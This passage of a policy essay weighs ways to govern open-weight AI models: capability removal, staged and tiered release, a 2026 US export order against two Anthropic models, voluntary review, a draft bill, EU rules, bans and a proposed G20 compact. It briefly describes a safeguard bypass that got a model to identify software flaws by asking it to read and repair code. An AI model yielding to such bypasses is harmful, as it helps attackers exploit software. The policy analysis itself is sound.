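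Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work. Finding a flaw requires understanding how a program works and how it handles unexpected input, and so does fixing a bug. A developer can leave hacking manuals out of the training data, but a model that is good at programming may still work out how to attack a program. Removing its programming ability as well would make it useless to many customers. A model can also practise on software by running it and observing the result, while an experiment on a virus requires a laboratory.

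The GRAM experiment included a cybersecurity module, but it doesn't establish whether deleting such a module makes a model worse at finding flaws in programs. The module's training text came from research papers, and the general text still contained a large amount of computer code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting papers about security, but the team did not test its ability to find flaws.

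Filtering and modules therefore work best in biology, the field where a short delay in release helps defenders least.

### What a higher cost achieves

O'Brien and colleagues largely accept the objection that anyone determined enough can restore what the developer removed. They write that 10,000 steps of training is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

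They expect good training material to be harder to get. Their documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though these were only a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble, though nobody has measured how much an attacker would need.

This barrier should stop most novices from restoring the knowledge themselves. The few experts who could get past it need the model less because they already understand the subject. But one of them could publish a restored version, perhaps without meaning any harm. For example, a university team doing vaccine research could add virology knowledge to an open model and share the result.

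Suppose 100 groups want to restore the missing knowledge and publish it. The cost stops 95 of them, and each of the other five has a 10% chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that a restored version appears is about 41% within one year and 79% within three. If the developer had removed nothing, everyone would have had the knowledge on the day of release.

So removing knowledge from a model delays misuse for an uncertain length of time. The delay is worth having if governments use it to prepare, but it can't justify publishing a model that would be catastrophic once somebody restored the knowledge.

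### Publishing a smaller model, or publishing later

When a developer can't remove a dangerous ability, it can publish a weaker model instead. Meta, for example, published its small Muse Glimmer models while the stronger Muse Spark was still closed. Users keep many of the benefits of open weights, but defenders sometimes need the strongest model they can run themselves, as Hugging Face did in July.

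Size is only a rough guide to danger. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others, so one rule for all open models would make little sense. But better training can make a small model as capable as an older large one, and far more people own a machine that can run the small one. A developer should therefore choose the smaller model only if tests show that it lacks the dangerous ability.

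A developer can also promise to publish every model after a fixed delay, for example a year after the first sale. Anyone can check whether the developer kept the promise, and start-ups can plan around the date. In the meantime, the developer can earn back some of its costs and watch how people misuse the hosted version. If the delay is longer than the usual lag of four to seven months, similar open models will probably be available by then, which reduces both the added risk and the added benefit.

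A fixed delay ends on schedule whether or not defenders are ready. Z.ai's two-week hold was far too short for repairs, and open-source maintainers still had a large backlog almost seven months after Project Glasswing began. A minimum delay followed by a test would be safer than a fixed date alone.

### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* proposes making a model's release depend on its tested risk. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as approved scientists get medical data from UK Biobank. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights.

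Tse and colleagues turn a similar idea into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer finds | What it does with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if people modify the model | Publishes them, with documentation, and watches for problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Releases in stages or to approved users, or hosts the model while it decides |
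| Red | The model crosses a line the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspends release until a new assessment |

The green zone sets the right test for open weights because it covers versions other people might make as well as the one the developer publishes. The yellow zone is riskier than it looks if approved users can download the model. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and the weights leaked onto the public internet about a week later. UK Biobank faces the same problem with its data, but anyone who finds a leaked model can also use it to do new work.

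Hosted fine-tuning avoids that risk. Thinking Machines sells a service, Tinker, that lets customers train a model on their own data while the company keeps the weights. Customers get much of the flexibility of an open model, and the company can still monitor them or end their access. The company would use such a service as a stage before open weights, and would release the weights only if the evidence supported it. It also says that a model too risky to publish today may become safe enough later as defences improve. *Beyond the Binary* says that some models may never be safe to open.

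Tiers also need a common test. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people develop weapons. The same month, DeepSeek published an update to its open R1 model that did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may still have been less dangerous. Nobody could tell, because the two companies had not run the same tests and no rule required them to.

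## Choosing a legal instrument

A government that wants to make every developer run the same tests, or to stop a release after a bad result, needs the legal power to do it. So far governments have mostly borrowed powers written for other purposes, such as controlling exports or keeping foreign equipment out of public contracts. Each power applies when a particular event happens, such as a transfer abroad, a sale, a contract or a product's first day on the market. Open weights are hard to govern this way because there may be no such event after somebody has downloaded them.

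### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. A few Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

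The two sides disagree about what happened next, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read and repair some code.

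At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times (2026), which cited a copy seen by Bloomberg, Anthropic now needed an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, until further notice, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

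The rule restricted foreigners' access based on nationality rather than location, so within hours Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. A company can guess a user's country from their network address, but a Canadian working in Chicago looks like any other customer there. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and even a good check would have left it at risk of breaking the rule. If it had ten million foreign users and wrongly cleared 1% of them, 100,000 people would have had unlicensed access.

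### Whether access counts as an export

American export law covers some transfers that never cross a border. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department usually publishes a new control and invites comments, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Before sending one to Anthropic, the department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

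Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

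Neither the regulation nor the interim controls fit the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order treated a British nurse and a Russian intelligence officer the same way. The interim controls raise a procedural question. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the Act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

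The larger difficulty is that users of a hosted model never receive the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

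The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a precedent that complicates that reply. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code. If that possibility doesn't bring object code under the rule, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should bring in a chat with Fable.

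Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a particular answer, such as working code for a cyberattack, might itself be controlled technology. But this would justify blocking only those answers, and Lutnick's letter covered both models entirely. To defend a complete ban this way, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

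Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any ruling had settled the question. A future administration could therefore use the same approach, and a company that received such a letter would have to decide within hours whether to obey it.

### How the order ended

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He credited "significant progress" in Anthropic's talks with the government, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

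In between, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's public explanation, as Fortune (2026) reported it, was that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

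The bypass seems to have added very little risk. In one case, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all eight succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders can repeat the test on the models that remain available. If the result holds, the order denied everyone an ability that they could get from other models.

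Officials may still have worried that one bypass would lead to a worse one. Anthropic admits that somebody will probably find a method that broadly defeats such safeguards. It had also spent two months saying publicly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had written the legal case against itself.

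The order put the burden of proof on the developer without specifying what it had to prove. It named no capability threshold, test or end date, so it lacked most of the parts of a usable condition. Without a published standard, outsiders also couldn't rule out favouritism. The administration had been in a public dispute with Anthropic since February, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities, though the dispute may not have influenced the order.

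### Why export law stops at published weights

Export law fits model weights better than it fits hosted access, because one person can hand a file of weights to another. Rozenshtein considers such a file the clearest example of controlled technology in the dispute. But export rules no longer apply once a developer has published the weights.

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology falls outside the export rules once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The regulation has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The department could add one for dangerous model weights, and there is precedent for treating a file differently because of what people could do with it.

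Such an exception would work only before publication, and it would have no practical effect on a Chinese developer posting from Hangzhou. A licence also requires the exporter to know who receives the goods. An earlier Just Security article on open models pointed out that developers would have to check every customer, which would end open access.

Custom licences make it harder to tell whether a model is exempt from export control. The open version of Meta's Muse Spark has revenue conditions for large commercial users, and a court might have to decide whether these restrict "further dissemination". If they do, export control would apply to that model but not to a slightly more open one under the permissive Apache licence, even though a criminal could download either.

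The US Constitution may limit such a rule too, though the appeals court's reasoning in the Bernstein case applies less well to model weights than to source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. The court's objections to the encryption rules suggest that these would be narrow standards for officials, quick decisions and review by a judge, none of which Lutnick's letter included.

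American export policy has moved back towards controlling chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some closed models but not published weights. The government never enforced it, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. It also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent the best American chips in other countries, although they needed a licence to buy them. Exporters now need a licence to supply an overseas data centre that they know will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries.

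This fits with *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), which argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A data centre operator can see a request to rent chips and refuse it, so the rule can slow the training of the next Kimi model, though it does nothing about the version people already have.

### Testing before release

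The US government now reviews some models before release, but only with the developer's consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for the arrangement, and officials presented it to the industry on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the review covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose risks to national security. During the 30-day review, the company must limit its employees' access to the model, store it under high security and keep detailed logs.

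Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is, because the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners who get early access are also secret. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using benchmarks that officials may classify, so a developer could fail a test without learning what it measured.

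The review is legally voluntary, but a company deciding whether to refuse it will consider what happened to Fable. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, complained that the country still had no predictable process set by statute. He said a framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies (reported by TechCentral.ie).

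Open models are exempt, and the framework places no restrictions on them after release. If two American companies finish equally capable models on the same day, the one that plans to host its model submits it and waits 30 days, even though it could withdraw the model later if something went wrong. The other can publish its weights that afternoon, after which it can't withdraw them. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were thinking of including open models. That would remove this difference for American developers, but not for Chinese ones, who have little reason to seek Washington's goodwill. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the policy adviser Joseph Hoefer told Axios.

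A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This position between a ban and an exemption seems right to me.

Anthropic's draft bill would replace voluntary review with a statute. The company had been showing it to members of Congress in confidence until Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would work like this:

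1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its leading models. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind reports it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The government can block the model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
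4. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government would have to prove its case to a court, and the evaluators would not need a licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of that part was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

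Safety advocates objected that the bill was weaker than Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, added that the bill would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. That depends on whether the June order was lawful. If Commerce may lawfully stop a model with an unexplained letter, requiring it to convince a judge would greatly weaken its power. If a court would have struck the letter down, the bill would give the government a power it doesn't reliably have.

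The bill's harm thresholds are fairly low, since one bad cyberattack can cost more than $1 billion. The word "imminent" limits the government's power more than those thresholds do. Suppose evaluators agree that a release would create a 1% chance each year of an outbreak that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, 200 times the bill's threshold. The developer's lawyers could still argue that the harm isn't imminent, because there is a 99% chance that the first year will pass without an outbreak. A threshold based on probability multiplied by harm would avoid this problem, but judges would then have to rule on estimates that experts dispute.

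The list of causes leaves gaps as well. A model that helped criminals commit 1,000 frauds of $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage without meeting the test, unless a court counted fraud as a cyberattack. For open weights, timing matters most, because periodic assessments could easily miss the day of publication, and a court order a week later would come too late to block the release. A bill meant to cover open models would need to require an assessment before each release of weights.

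### Europe's exemption for open models

Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a developer needs no permission to release a general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 removes the first two duties, but not the copyright policy or the training summary, if the model has a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

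Some downloadable models don't qualify. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission gave examples of terms that disqualify a licence, including limits based on the number of users and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Kimi K3's terms for companies that sell access to it probably disqualify it, while Meta's Muse Glimmer, released under Apache 2.0, should qualify.

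The relief also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not the weights are open. A common estimate of the computing used in training is:

*operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

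With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would cross the compute threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot trained the earlier K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably over the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is probably under it, because its 2.1 million chip-hours of training, at an assumed 400 trillion operations per second per chip, come to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The threshold also determines who has the burden of proof. A developer whose model is above the threshold has to carry out the duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission has to make the case for designating a model below it as risky.

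The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek therefore has two more years to comply for its original R1 than OpenAI had for gpt-oss, which OpenAI published three days after the duties began.

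Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger, since efficient training or distillation can keep a capable model under the threshold. Enforcement is also limited once a model's weights are published. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which works if the model is hosted. If the weights are public, it can fine the developer and have official copies taken down, but people who have the files can keep using them. *Beyond the Binary* counts this among the risks that current governance frameworks are not equipped to handle.

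### Bans on using Chinese models

American officials who want to act against Chinese open models can't stop developers from publishing them, so the debate is about who may use them. In summer 2026 the proposals included making companies liable for hosting the models, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. The officials were partly retaliating against Chinese developers, whom they accused of distilling American models.

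The government could bar federal contractors from using the models, as the House committees recommended in November, or bar American cloud companies from hosting them. A hosting ban would affect most American users of the largest models, because few of them own enough hardware to run Kimi K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but agrees that firms providing access are often best placed to prevent misuse.

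A ban could not be enforced against a small model on a private laptop, an untraced model renamed inside another product, or any user abroad, so it would do little against the misuse that worries supporters of withholding. An American hospital investigating a ransomware attack would lose GLM-5.3 even though the foreign gang behind the attack could still use it. A ban makes more sense as protection against dependence on a foreign supplier, or against hidden flaws in a model that runs a power grid. Both aims call for rules limited to sensitive systems.

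The legal basis would be stronger for a ban on commercial hosting than for a ban on downloads. The main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, has an exception for "informational materials", which might cover model weights released as a free file. Executive Order 13873 lets the government act against foreign adversaries' technology in American networks. According to Harvard Law Review, it was a poor basis for the Fable order because it was designed for imports. Chinese models are imports, so it would suit them fairly well.

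Most of these proposals would let the government ban a model because of its country of origin, without showing that it is dangerous. Such a ban would be quick to apply but inaccurate, since it would cover a harmless Chinese translation model but not a risky French model. Just Security warns that if the United States also restricted its own open models, universities and governments that can't afford closed ones would build on Chinese models instead.

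### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. But foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of access that Lutnick's letter cut off.

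*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The rules exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, much as American law does. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

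In July, President Xi Jinping had called for openness together with control, and the draft contains some of each. Its exemption protects the models that have made Chinese developers popular abroad. Its licensing could let officials intervene just before a developer publishes weights, the last moment when a refusal would have any effect. A simplified licence could be a formality or a real check, depending on how officials use it.

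The exporter of a listed technology bears the burden of proof, but nobody bears it for technology that is already public. Developers therefore have a reason to publish before the final list appears, which is the opposite of what a ministry worried about misuse would want. The registration requirement may be partly meant to prevent this.

### The Manchester Compact

National rules leave a gap wherever another country allows what they forbid. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that governments agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial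 use.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement on international principles, because the United States, China and the European Union all belong to it. But its members work by consensus, so any one of them can weaken the text. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). If the talks take years, Britain could have neither the principles nor a bill in the meantime.

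"Control" is also ambiguous when applied to open weights. No open-weight model could comply if the term means that the developer must be able to switch the model off, but nearly all could if it means that whoever runs the model must be able to stop it. Negotiators could agree on the principle while disagreeing about whether Kimi K3 complies, and would discover this only when they wrote the rules.

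The nuclear treaty paired limits with inspections and promised access, and a stronger compact would probably do the same. The proposal's terms "independent checks" and "beneficial use" could be developed into similar provisions, but so far it has no inspectors, no test and no promise of specific access.

### The instruments compared

A government can combine these instruments. It could require tests before any release, use chip controls to slow foreign developers who refuse to test, and reserve bans for sensitive systems. The table classifies a rule as withholding if nobody may have the technology without permission, and as access if people may have it unless somebody makes a case against it.

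| Instrument | What it controls | Burden of proof | Open weights | Where it breaks | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export order, June 2026 | Foreigners' access to two hosted models | On the developer, with no stated test | Out of reach once published | Nationality is hard to check, and access may not be an export | Withholding |
| US voluntary review | Release of leading closed models | Unclear, because the criteria are secret | Exempt | Developers can decline, or publish weights without review | Withholding for 30 days, by consent; access for open models |
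| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use of a model that poses an imminent listed risk | On the government, in court | A block works only before publication | Serious risks may not count as "imminent" | Access |
| EU AI Act | Developers' duties when they put a model on the market | On the developer above 10²⁵ operations; on the Commission below | Fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Computing power is a rough measure, and nobody can recall copies | Access, with conditions |
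| US ban on Chinese models (proposed) | Hosting, or use by contractors | On nobody; origin is enough | The main target | Private copies, hidden use and foreign users | Withholding |
| China's draft export controls | Transfers of 23 listed technologies | On the exporter | Exempt if already public; simplified licences for new exports | Developers may publish before the list is final | Withholding for listed technology; access for public technology |
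| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Governments' own commitments | Not yet assigned | Not yet addressed | No enforcement, and "control" has two meanings | Neither yet |
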